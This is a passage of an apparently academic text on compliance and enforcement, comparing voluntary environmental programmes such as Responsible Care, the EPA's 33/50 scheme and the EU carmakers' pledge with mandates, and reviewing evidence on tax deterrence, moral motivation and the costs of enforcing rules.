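The result is worse if the holdouts are the biggest polluters, who may also have the most to pay. If those ten factories produce 400 of the 1,000 tonnes, the campaign achieves only 60 per cent of the possible benefit. In a fishery, the holdouts can also catch some of the fish that the others leave.

Compliance may not stay at 90 per cent, either. Suppose that out of a hundred people, ten never comply and forty always do. Another twenty comply only if more than 90 people are complying, and the last thirty only if at least 80 are. If everyone except the ten starts by complying, the twenty see that only 90 are complying and stop. That leaves 70, so the thirty stop as well, and compliance settles at 40. Feldman warns that this can happen when governments rely on voluntary compliance, and that people may stop merely because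 they overestimate how many others are cheating. A penalty that made the ten comply would also keep the other fifty complying.

Preventing some harms requires compliance above a threshold. If each case of a disease would infect five others in a population without immunity, an outbreak dies out once more than 80 per cent of people are immune. With a vaccine that fully blocks infection, 90 per cent uptake is therefore enough to end the outbreak, but 70 per cent lets the disease keep spreading.

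Partial compliance is least useful when a single defector can cause the whole harm, as one gap in a sea wall can let in a flood. The table assumes that each party decides independently.

| Number of parties | Chance that nobody defects, if each is 90% likely to comply | How likely each must be to comply for a 95% chance that nobody defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 81% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.5% |
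| 100 | About 1 in 38,000 | 99.95% |

Persuasion can still delay a disaster when each defector might cause it but is not certain to. Suppose a hundred laboratories handle a dangerous virus, and each one that ignores the safety rules has a 1 per cent chance a year of letting it escape. If none of them follows the rules, the chance of an escape is 63 per cent a year. If ninety follow them perfectly, it falls to just under 10 per cent. But if the other ten keep ignoring them for twenty years, the chance of at least one escape is about 87 per cent.

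If nine in ten laboratories comply, the risk is the same whether they were persuaded or threatened with a fine. To get close to 99.95 per cent compliance, a government would probably have to control who can obtain the virus.

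## Voluntary programmes compared with mandates

Governments and trade associations often invite firms to join voluntary programmes, and the published results usually look good. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024), for example, reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45 per cent since 2017, but that figure alone isn't enough to judge whether the programme works.

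The effect of a voluntary programme is hard to measure partly because firms that join differ from firms that don't. Suppose half the plants in an industry are about to replace their old boilers and will cut emissions by 30 per cent anyway, while the rest will cut by 10 per cent. If the first half join a programme that does nothing, members' cuts will still be 20 percentage points larger than non-members'. If the firms that join are instead the ones struggling most, an effective programme can appear to do nothing. Both are cases of selection bias, in which differences that joining did not cause distort the comparison between members and non-members.

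The target may also match what would have happened without the programme. If cleaner equipment is already reducing an industry's emissions by 5 per cent a year, they will be 23 per cent lower after five years, and the industry will meet a 20 per cent target without any extra effort.

Finally, firms may be responding to a threatened law. When a government is drafting a bill, members and non-members may both clean up to prepare for it or to head it off. Comparing the two groups then shows no effect, while comparing this year with last year shows a large one, and neither comparison measures how much firms do out of goodwill.

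### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most of the public didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The programme listed more than a hundred management practices but set no emissions target. Companies chose their own goals and assessed their own progress every year. A board member described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it. The association could expel members, but a decade later it had never expelled one for falling short.

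King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, could compare members with non-members because a federal law requires American plants to report their toxic releases. They used data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. After 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members, although this difference was no longer detectable when they relied on companies that had joined or left during the period. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look successful.

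That last test is weak because few companies joined or left. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the circumstances of a company's other plants, which can make the company more likely to join without affecting the plant being studied. For example, local pressure to clean up a New Jersey plant gives the company more reason to join, and joining also enrols its Louisiana plant, where nothing else has changed.

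Before the correction, members seemed to be doing far better than non-members, with toxic air pollution per employee falling by 11.8 per cent a year against 2.6 per cent. The correction removed this advantage. In the published version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, equivalent to about four years of the industry's normal progress. The method assumes that pressure in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana only through membership. The estimate makes the programme look better than it was if the company shared cleaner technology between the two plants, and worse if it moved dirty production south.

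The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Comparing each member's plant with a similar non-member's gives a reduction less than a quarter as large. The programme may have reduced accidents but not pollution because an explosion damages the plant where it happens and makes the news, while a company can release a little more solvent than it needs to for years without much trouble.

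King and Lenox suspected that the programme lacked informed outsiders to check on members. In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory, which let researchers test whether such checks helped. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no detectable effect on emissions, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found none on accidents. A likely reason is that the codes told companies how to manage pollution but set no limits on emissions, so an auditor could confirm that a company had a pollution plan without finding out whether the plan worked.

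### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began writing to companies, asking them to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It aimed to cut the national total from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Companies set their own goals and faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out. Nearly 1,300 joined. EPA (1999) reports that the total had halved by 1994, a year early. By 1995 participants had cut their releases by 64 per cent and other companies by 40 per cent.

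Counting from 1988 made the programme's results look considerably better. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a review by the auditing arm of Congress, found that about 40 per cent of the cuts reported up to 1992 came before the programme started, and that companies outside it made about 26 per cent of them. The Montreal Protocol also contributed by requiring countries to phase out 1,1,1-trichloroethane, an ozone-damaging solvent that accounted for a fifth of the total reduction by 1996. In the EPA's defence, releases of the chemicals that the treaty did not cover also fell by half by 1995.

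The EPA's totals allow a rough test of whether joining mattered. The table shows the average fall per year in each group's releases.

| | Before the programme (1988–1990) | During the programme (1990–1995) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Non-participants | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Participants were cutting pollution three times as fast as other companies before the EPA invited anyone to join. Once the programme began, both groups sped up, non-participants slightly more. This test therefore shows no benefit from joining, though it would miss any benefit from companies that the EPA's letter prompted to cut pollution without signing up.

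More careful studies disagree. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) looked at 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined, and compared those that made their own commitment with those that did not. Releases fell, but not because of the commitments. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) found that participating factories cut their releases significantly faster. According to Vidovic and Khanna, that study also included factories whose parent companies had stayed out. This could explain the conflict. If head offices that joined told all their factories to clean up, a comparison within those companies would miss the effect. But including other companies makes the comparison more exposed to selection bias.

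Even if Bi and Khanna are right, 33/50 was not a purely voluntary success. The law required plants to report what they released, which let everyone see each plant's releases, and Harrison credits this compulsory disclosure with supporting the programme.

### The carmakers' pledge and the law that replaced it

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008 (Council of the European Union, 2008). Japanese and Korean makers promised the same for 2009. The average had been 186 grams in 1995, and Zemo's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force* reports 158 grams in 2007. With a year left, the industry had cut 28 of the 46 grams it needed to cut. The European Commission (2010) calls the objectives of that period "only partly achieved".

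Almost every large carmaker selling in Europe had signed up to the pledge, so there is no comparison group. Some of the 28-gram reduction would surely have happened anyway, since buyers were switching to diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre. The campaign group Transport & Environment argues in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that the pledge was visibly failing by 2006 and that this led to binding targets.

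The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a compulsory average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. A maker that missed its target could owe up to 95 euros per car for each gram over. The official average fell to about 120 grams by 2015, a drop of nearly 5 grams a year from 2007 and about twice the pace under the pledge. Other factors also contributed to the fall. Transport & Environment mentions record oil prices and new car taxes based on carbon dioxide, and a summary on Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, attributes part of the 2009 fall to the recession.

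A bigger problem is that the official figures came from laboratory tests. Reynaert, in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, found that carmakers lowered their ratings by 14 per cent by both improving technology and gaming the tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars emitted about 9 per cent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42 per cent more in 2015. At those rates, a 2015 car rated at 130 grams emits about 185 on the road, the same as a 2001 car rated at 170.

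The mandate outperformed the pledge by a wide margin in official emissions measurements, but by much less on the road. The threat of a fine gave carmakers a strong reason to lower the number that regulators measured. Reynaert concludes that the standard missed its emission target and didn't benefit society overall, but estimates that it would have with stronger enforcement.

### Sugar in food and sugar in drinks

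In 2016 the British government asked food companies to voluntarily cut the sugar in products such as biscuits, cereals, yogurts and chocolate by 20 per cent by 2020. The same year it announced a levy on soft drinks, which took effect in 2018. Makers paid 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24 pence a litre, or about 8 pence a can, on those with at least 8 grams. Companies could keep their recipes and pay the levy, so it was not strictly a mandate to cut sugar.

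According to the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities' 2022 progress report, the sales-weighted average sugar content of foods in the voluntary categories fell by about 3.5 per cent between 2015 and 2020, compared with about 46 per cent for drinks covered by the levy.

Only part of that gap can be due to the levy, because drinks are easier to change than foods. A company can replace the sugar in lemonade with a sweetener and water. In a biscuit, sugar also provides bulk and texture, and chocolate without much sugar is a different product. Even within the voluntary programme, sugar fell by around 14 per cent in cereals and yogurts but hardly changed in chocolate.

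Milk drinks make a fairer comparison, since the levy exempted them and the government gave them a voluntary target instead. Their sugar fell by more than a fifth, which suggests that much of the difference between lemonade and biscuits comes from the product. But the government had also said it would review the exemption in 2020 based on the companies' progress, so makers of milk drinks were cutting sugar while facing a possible tax. Biscuit makers had only a vague warning about "other levers", and no biscuit tax followed when they missed the target.

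### The nuclear operators' institute

The best case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power, where failure could be catastrophic. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran America's reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and grade their plants. By the industry's count, emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute for his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

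Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the institute. Every operator joined, so there are again no non-members to compare with, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. But the institute clearly did things that Responsible Care did not, and King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, give several reasons why it could.

The institute had few members, so each could watch the others. Price regulation limited competition, so a company that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to one that spent less. The commission was also, in Rees's phrase, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute normally kept its assessments private, but by 2000 it had twice shown one to the commission, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

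Operators also shared the consequences of an accident, because another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Chemical companies had a similar problem. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed others, that this harm grew after a major crisis in the industry, and that it shrank after Responsible Care began. But King and Lenox point out that fishers who overfish lose the fish, whereas chemical companies that pollute lose mainly their reputation, which a trade association can repair with publicity. The harm to other firms could therefore shrink even if no plant got cleaner.

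### When the threat of a law does the work

When firms do something only because they expect a law otherwise, the threat of regulation is the cause. If the threat is credible, this is coercion under the working definition, even though firms that refuse are not yet breaking any rule. The results of a legally voluntary programme can therefore be due to coercion.

A threat against a whole industry creates a collective problem of its own. Suppose a law would cost an industry 200, while a voluntary clean-up would cost 30 and reduce the chance of the law from 60 to 20 per cent. The clean-up is worthwhile for the industry because it reduces the expected cost of the law by 80. If there are two equal firms, each pays 15 to clean up its half and lowers the chance of the law by 20 points, which saves it 20 on average. Each will therefore act whatever the other does. If there are ten equal firms, each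 pays 3 to lower the chance by 4 points, which saves it only 0.8 on average. All ten want to avoid the law, but each does better by leaving the clean-up to the others. The nuclear institute could avoid this problem because it could direct the regulator's attention to a single plant.

To separate the effect of a threat from that of goodwill, a researcher needs to compare firms that heard the same appeal but faced different threats. For instance, a proposed law might apply only to plants above a certain size, which would let the researcher compare plants just above and just below that size. The threat might also end suddenly because a government loses an election, in which case firms that made cuts out of fear should stop, while those acting out of goodwill should continue. A regulator could also run an experiment by mentioning the possible law in a randomly chosen half of its letters.

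Little evidence separates the effect of joining a voluntary programme from the effect of the regulatory threat behind it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014) examines a scheme for metal finishers, chosen because it had a credible regulatory threat, explicit goals, a measured baseline and data on non-participants. Those features are enough to judge what joining added, but measuring the effect of the threat also requires that some firms had more reason than others to fear regulation.

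The evidence on who joined 33/50 is only suggestive. Innes and Sam (2008) report that earlier studies traced participation partly to green marketing and potential legal liability. Vidovic and Khanna cite two studies in which factories with more inspections or penalties under the Clean Air Act were more likely to take part. Those factories may have joined because they feared the regulator. They may also have been dirtier, since inspectors visit dirty factories more often, and so had more pollution to cut.

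### Reviews of many schemes

The OECD reviewed voluntary environmental schemes in 2003 and concluded that most had met their targets, but only a few had clearly improved on what would have happened anyway. In the 33/50 programme, for example, the EPA could measure the pledges of 779 companies. Of these, 593 (76 per cent) kept their pledges, but researchers still disagree about whether the programme reduced pollution.

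A more critical review in 2015 by the RSPB, a British conservation charity, assessed 161 schemes and judged that more than 80 per cent did poorly on at least one of three measures: the ambition of their targets, whether they met them, and how many firms took part. The charity campaigns for stronger environmental law, and its figure includes schemes that may have done well on the other two measures. In 2008, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled studies that compared participants with non-participants instead of judging schemes against targets. They found that non-participants had improved by 7.7 per cent more on average.

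### What the better schemes had in common

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King, who worked on the Responsible Care study, lists some features of effective programmes. They draw on the coercive power of outside groups or the threat of regulation, they judge compliance clearly and impartially, often with third-party checks, and they give members a place to negotiate new rules. The later results on certification suggest that outside checks also need to cover the harm itself. Inspectors at a reactor, for example, could watch the operators at work and count the shutdowns.

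It also matters whether a firm suffers from its own failure. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents, which are expensive for the plant that has them, but not routine pollution, which mostly harms other people. Where the harm falls on outsiders, the more successful schemes were backed by the threat of a penalty against a particular firm or a small group of firms, as with the nuclear operators and the makers of milk drinks. The carmakers also faced a law, but it was ten years away and would apply to all of them regardless of how each had behaved.

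Mandates need good measurement at least as much as voluntary programmes do, because a penalty gives firms a reason to cheat on the test. Measurement was easier for the soft drinks levy than for the car regulation, because anyone with a laboratory can check the sugar in a bottle, and it is the same sugar that the customer drinks.

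## Why people obey rules that carry penalties

The fine in the ten-person game worked because every free rider was certain to pay it. Real inspectors miss many offences, so offenders can weigh their gain against a penalty that may never arrive. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in this way in 1968, and Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to tax evasion in 1972. In its simplest form, a self-interested person complies if

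*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from breaking the rule. People who dislike risk will comply at somewhat lower penalties.

Withholding a unit in the ten-person game gains 0.7, so to deter it, the penalty per unit has to exceed 3.5 if the chance of detection is 20 per cent, and 70 if it is 1 per cent. Penalties this large soon become impractical. Even at 20 per cent, someone who keeps all 10 units has to face a fine of more than 35. A lone free rider ends with 37 and could barely pay it. If only three others contribute, the free rider has 19 and can't pay the full fine, which weakens the threat.

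Large penalties can also seem unfair. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011) suggest in *Self-Organization for Collective Action* that penalties too small to deter are arguably more common than ones that deter, partly because people may break a rule by mistake and courts may punish innocent people. If so, fear of the penalty can't be the only reason people obey.

### The tax puzzle

An American who hides income on which the tax is 100 dollars owes 175 dollars plus interest if caught, because the civil penalty for fraud is 75 per cent of the unpaid tax. On these figures, hiding the income saves money on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 57 per cent. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, audits well under 1 per cent of individual returns. If audits were the only way to get caught, nearly everyone would save money on average by cheating. But the Committee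 for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap* reports that since 2001 Americans have generally paid 82 to 85 per cent of what they owe without the IRS having to pursue them.

People obey tax rules partly because the IRS can catch them without auditing them. Employers and banks report what they paid each person, and the IRS's computers compare those reports with tax returns. A worker who leaves out a salary is therefore very likely to get caught. The IRS's estimates for 2014 to 2016 show that misreporting depends heavily on what income the agency can see.

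| Type of income | What the IRS receives | Share misreported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages and salaries | A report, and tax withheld by the employer | 1% |
| Pensions, interest and dividends | A report | 6% |
| Capital gains and partnership income | A partial report | 15% |
| Sole traders' profits and rents | Little or nothing | 55% |

Official estimates still use these rates, because the IRS projects the behaviour it measured in those years onto later ones. The rates include honest mistakes, which are also more likely when nobody sends the taxpayer a form showing the correct amount.

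*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured evasion more directly, through an experiment in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. In the working paper version, the evasion rate was 0.3 per cent for income that a third party had reported and 37 per cent for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95 per cent of all income, so overall evasion was about 2 per cent.

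The next year, officials sent randomly chosen people in both halves a letter threatening an audit. Kleven and colleagues found that people declared more self-reported income after receiving a letter, especially when the stated chance of an audit was higher. People who had already been audited also declared more. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), they concluded that evasion is low in rich countries mainly because third-party reporting makes cheating difficult, and less because taxpayers are morally reluctant to cheat.

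That conclusion is convincing for wages, where honest and dishonest employees have little choice but to file the same return. It is less convincing for income that nobody else reported, since Danes still declared nearly two-thirds of what the auditors could find. Some of them may have been honest, and others may have worried that a customer's records would expose them. The auditors probably missed some cash payments, which would make the true evasion rate higher.

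A church tax in Germany gives a cleaner measure of willingness to comply. Nadja Dwenger, Henrik Kleven and colleagues reported in 2016 that about one in five members of a Protestant church in Bavaria paid what they owed in a small local tax, even though the church had never enforced it.

### What the American enforcement cuts have done

The American government sharply cut the IRS's staff in 2025. NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports the Treasury inspector general's figures: enforcement and collection staff fell by 27 per cent, and revenue from audits fell by 35 per cent, from $10 billion to $6.5 billion. Audits of partnerships, which the previous administration had targeted along with wealthy individuals, fell by 76 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The IRS also started 30 per cent fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than in the year before, according to the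 Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

These figures show that fewer auditors collect less money, but they don't show whether taxpayers have become less honest. Total collections reached a record $5.3 trillion in the same year, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026), but they don't measure honesty either, because tax receipts grow with incomes and prices. To measure a change in honesty, researchers need an estimate of what people owed. The IRS has delayed its next one, so the estimate for 2022 is still the latest, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

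A study described in Thomson Reuters' *Researchers link IRS staffing cuts, reporting gaps to weaker compliance* comes closer to measuring behaviour. It compared states that have their own income tax, where people gain more by not filing, with states that don't. Tax filings fell by 3.2 per cent in the states more exposed to IRS cuts. The study attributes about 2.5 percentage points of this to weaker enforcement and the rest to poorer help for taxpayers. This is some evidence that people filed less because deterrence weakened, provided nothing else affected filing differently in the two groups of states.

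If Americans behave like the Danes, most of the damage from the 2025 cuts will come from cheating by landlords and business owners. Employees can't cheat much more than before, because their employers still report their wages.

### Letters about duty and letters about audits

In 1995, Minnesota tested whether people pay tax out of duty or fear by sending different letters to randomly chosen taxpayers. In one letter, the state told about 1,700 people that it would closely examine their next return. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian found that recipients on low and middle incomes then reported more tax. The effect was larger for people with business or farm income, who had more opportunity to cheat. People on high incomes reported less, perhaps because they saw the return as an opening bid in a negotiation with the auditor. Two other letters, one about the services that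 taxes pay for and one saying that most people pay honestly, had little or no detectable effect.

An Austrian trial had similar results. Gerlinde Fellner, Rupert Sausgruber and Christian Traxler studied letters sent to about 50,000 potential evaders of the television licence fee. Getting any letter made people much more likely to pay, and warning them of a high risk of detection increased the effect. Adding a moral appeal made no difference. Information about how many others paid also had no added effect on average, but it did increase payment in places where people believed evasion was common.

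Appeals to a norm did better in Britain. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues tested reminders to people who were late paying their tax. A reminder that nine in ten people pay on time, and that the recipient was in the small minority who had not, raised the share who paid within about three weeks by roughly 5 percentage points. But these people had already declared what they owed, and the tax office could pursue them for it, so getting them to pay sooner was easier than getting a builder to declare cash income.

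### Willing, provided that others comply

The political scientist Margaret Levi gave an explanation in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that fits the Austrian exception. She called taxpaying "quasi-voluntary" compliance, voluntary because most people choose to pay and "quasi" because the state punishes those it catches not paying. In her account, people pay willingly if they believe the government will keep its side of the bargain and other taxpayers will keep theirs. Willing payers may not fear the penalty themselves, but it gives them some confidence that others aren't taking advantage of them.

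Suppose that seven players in the ten-person game will give everything as long as no more than two others hold back, and that the other three are selfish. Without a penalty, the three keep their money, the seven respond by keeping theirs, and everyone ends with 10. If a modest fine deters just one of the three, only two people hold back, so the seven are willing to give again. Eight people put in 80 units, and each of them ends with 24. The fine changes what all eight do, although it deters only one of them. The seven would say, if asked, that they didn't fear the fine, and someone might wrongly conclude that it was unnecessary.

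People may also obey because they think an authority is entitled to their obedience, which the psychologist Tom Tyler calls legitimacy. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate said they broke the law less often, and legitimacy mattered more than how likely they thought they were to get caught. Whether they saw the authorities as legitimate depended more on whether officials treated them fairly than on whether they got the result they wanted.

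Tyler relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and law-abiding people may simply have better experiences with the police. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that researchers had not yet shown that fairer treatment causes people to obey the law more. The correlation between fair treatment and obedience is well established, but a government can't be confident that more polite officers will reduce speeding.

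### When a fine replaces a duty

We can add duty to the deterrence condition. If *m* is the guilt or shame that a person would feel about breaking a rule, measured in the same units as the gain, they comply when

*p* × *F* + *m* > *g*

A fine makes compliance more likely if *m* stays the same. But if introducing the fine lowers *m* by more than *p* × *F*, it makes compliance less likely.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini seem to have found such a case in Israeli day-care centres, which they described in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind with the children. The researchers counted late arrivals at ten centres in Haifa for twenty weeks. After the fourth week, six of the centres began to charge parents 10 shekels, a little under 3 dollars, for coming more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, late arrivals rose to about twice their earlier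 level. The centres dropped the fine after the sixteenth week, but lateness stayed high. There was no similar rise at the four centres that never had a fine.

One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Suppose a parent values another half hour at work at 20 shekels but would pay 25 to avoid the guilt of keeping the teacher waiting. Without a fine, the parent comes on time. If paying a 10-shekel fine removes the guilt, the parent stays at work.

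The fine may not have changed anyone's sense of duty. The study covered only ten centres in one city, and nobody measured guilt. Gneezy and Rustichini considered another explanation: parents may have worried that repeated lateness would have some serious consequence, such as losing the child's place, until they learned from the small fine how lenient the centre was. This would also explain why they kept coming late after the fine ended. A fine of 100 shekels might well have reduced lateness, regardless of its effect on guilt.

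Other penalties have not had this effect. When Dwenger and colleagues introduced a threat of enforcement for the German church tax, they found no sign that it reduced willingness to pay among people who had been paying without one. A penalty may be more likely to reduce willingness when it is a small fine for something people had regarded as a favour, and few people think of income tax that way.

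### Penalties that people choose

Who makes the rule may also matter. In 2012 researchers at Indiana University had 160 students, in groups of four, play a version of the token-gathering game that Janssen and colleagues used to test chat. After three rounds without rules, half the groups voted on a rule, such as waiting a minute before collecting tokens or dividing the screen into four plots. The researchers imposed the same rules on the other groups. In half the groups of each kind, players could also pay one token to take two from another player, until the researchers withdrew this power for the last three rounds.

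Groups that had chosen their rule and could fine one another collected the most tokens. Groups that could fine one another but had no say in the rule collected the fewest, fewer even than groups with neither a vote nor fines. Once the fines ended, the groups that had been given fines but no vote used up their tokens about 125 seconds into each four-minute round, while the other groups made theirs last about 210 seconds.

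Voting did not help much without fines. In nearly every group that voted, the winning rule had the support of only two of the four players, and the other two often ignored it if nobody could fine them. When players could fine one another, those who had not supported the rule followed it long enough to see it work, and many kept following it afterwards. There were only ten groups of each kind, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Players fined one another only 66 times in the whole experiment, which suggests the possibility of a fine mattered more than the fines themselves.

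A penalty too small to deter can still improve compliance if people vote for it. *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-Deterrent* (Feld and Tyran 2005) reports a public goods experiment in which mild penalties failed when the experimenters imposed them, but compliance was much better when the players had voted for them. The vote led players to expect others to contribute, and people tended to contribute when they expected many others to. This is close to Levi's account of taxpayers. As in the experiments by Ostrom and colleagues, groups that choose a penalty may comply more because their members are already more cooperative. It is also uncertain how well the result extends to a country, where most people vote for a party rather than a particular fine.

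### Starting with trust

Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which puts discussion before sanctions, is meant to secure the benefits of penalties without making people less willing to comply. An inspector who opens with a fine may antagonise a firm that would have fixed the problem if asked. If inspectors never fine anybody, honest firms have to compete with cheats, and some may stop complying themselves. Escalating only against firms that refuse to cooperate reduces both risks.

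This approach works only if the inspector deals with the same firms repeatedly and can carry out the most severe threats. An agency that visits once in ten years will rarely get past the first warning. The approach is also a poor fit for a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, because the first serious breach could start an epidemic before the inspector can escalate.

In *Can Governments Trust Their Citizens?* (2025), Feldman thinks that governments should rely more on trust than they do. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, schools could install temperature scanners at every entrance or ask parents to confirm each morning that their child had no fever. Asking was cheaper and encouraged responsibility, but a parent who had to get to work could lie. Feldman accepts that a minority will always exploit good faith, and proposes "differentiated trust", in which regulators use data to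 focus enforcement on likely cheats and give everyone else more freedom. Third-party reporting already works somewhat like this, because the IRS has little reason to bother an employee whose return matches the employer's report.

Feldman's proposal still depends on checking. *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance?* recommends that governments "trust but verify", and concedes that they may lose some of the benefits of trust by verifying. *Can Corporations Be Trusted?* argues that competition and duties to shareholders may weaken a company's willingness to comply for its own sake, although other features of companies make trust easier. Feldman also acknowledges that studies have found that inner motivation has fairly small effects on compliance.

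Trust seems a better policy for the morning fever check than for rental income. Most parents already care whether other children get sick, and a few false answers do limited harm if the disease is mild. When the IRS can't see a kind of income, Americans misreport more than half of it, so trusting landlords would be expensive unless most of them report much more accurately than average.

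## The costs of compliance and of enforcement

The IRS could find far more hidden rent by auditing every landlord, but it would have to pay the auditors, and honest landlords would lose days looking for receipts. Every enforced rule has costs like these, and people who argue about a rule often count only some of them. Suppose a government makes every dye works filter its waste water. The costs are:

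- Direct costs. The works has to buy, run and eventually replace the filter.
- Paperwork. Someone has to test the water, keep records and show them to an inspector.
- Forgone options. A less harmful dye might have protected the river for less money, but the law says "filter".
- Competitive loss. A works that complies while its rivals don't has higher costs than they do and may lose customers.
- The state's own costs. The government pays for inspectors, laboratories and courts.

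Fines are not on this list because they move money to the treasury without using up labour or materials, except in collecting them. The same is true of payments for pollution permits. The EU's auctions of carbon permits raised 38.8 billion euros in 2024, according to the European Commission (2025). The companies that bought the permits bore that expense, but governments could spend the money on something else.

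When a rule prevents companies from using a cheaper way to comply, the lost savings are easy to overlook because they don't appear on any bill. American power stations can reduce their sulphur dioxide emissions by installing scrubbers, which remove the gas from the smoke, or by burning coal with less sulphur. After the government deregulated the railways, the average cost of shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) point out in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that a law requiring scrubbers everywhere might have stopped companies from using this cheaper method. Congress instead let companies choose how to cut emissions. Of the 263 generating units that had to make cuts first, 52 per cent relied mainly on changing or blending their coal, and only about 10 per cent installed scrubbers.

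Replacing regulation with private property still leaves the state with costs. In 1991 Terry Anderson and Donald Leal proposed extending property rights to rivers, wildlife and the air so that markets could protect them. The legal scholar Krier replies in *The Tragedy of the Commons, Part Two* that some agency would have to decide what the rights are and who gets them, and that courts or someone else would have to protect those rights. A pasture open to everyone costs less to administer, at least until overgrazing ruins it.

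### Why firms may want a rule they would not follow alone

Suppose ten dye works each sell 1,000 rolls of cloth a year at 100 a roll and make a profit of 10 per roll. A filter adds 6 to the cost of each roll.

| | Price | Profit per roll | Rolls sold by each works | Yearly profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody filters | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| One works filters and keeps its price | 100 | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 (the others still earn 10,000) |
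| All ten filter | 106 | 10 | 950 | 9,500 |

If only one works filters, it loses 6,000 a year, because it can't raise its price without losing customers to the other nine. When the law requires all ten to filter, they can all charge 106, and customers pay for the filters. Each then loses only the 500 it would have earned on the cloth that people no longer buy.

An owner who would give up 1,000 a year for a clean river will therefore refuse to be the only one to install a filter, but will vote for a law that requires every owner to install one. The law also gets the owner a cleaner river for the money, since a single filter removes only a tenth of the pollution. It is not hypocritical for the owner to campaign for the law while still polluting.

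The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar case in 1973. Ice hockey players knew that helmets could prevent serious head injuries, but many didn't wear them because their opponents didn't. A helmet slightly restricts a player's vision, and nobody wanted to be the only one at a disadvantage. A player could sensibly leave the helmet off and still vote to make helmets compulsory.

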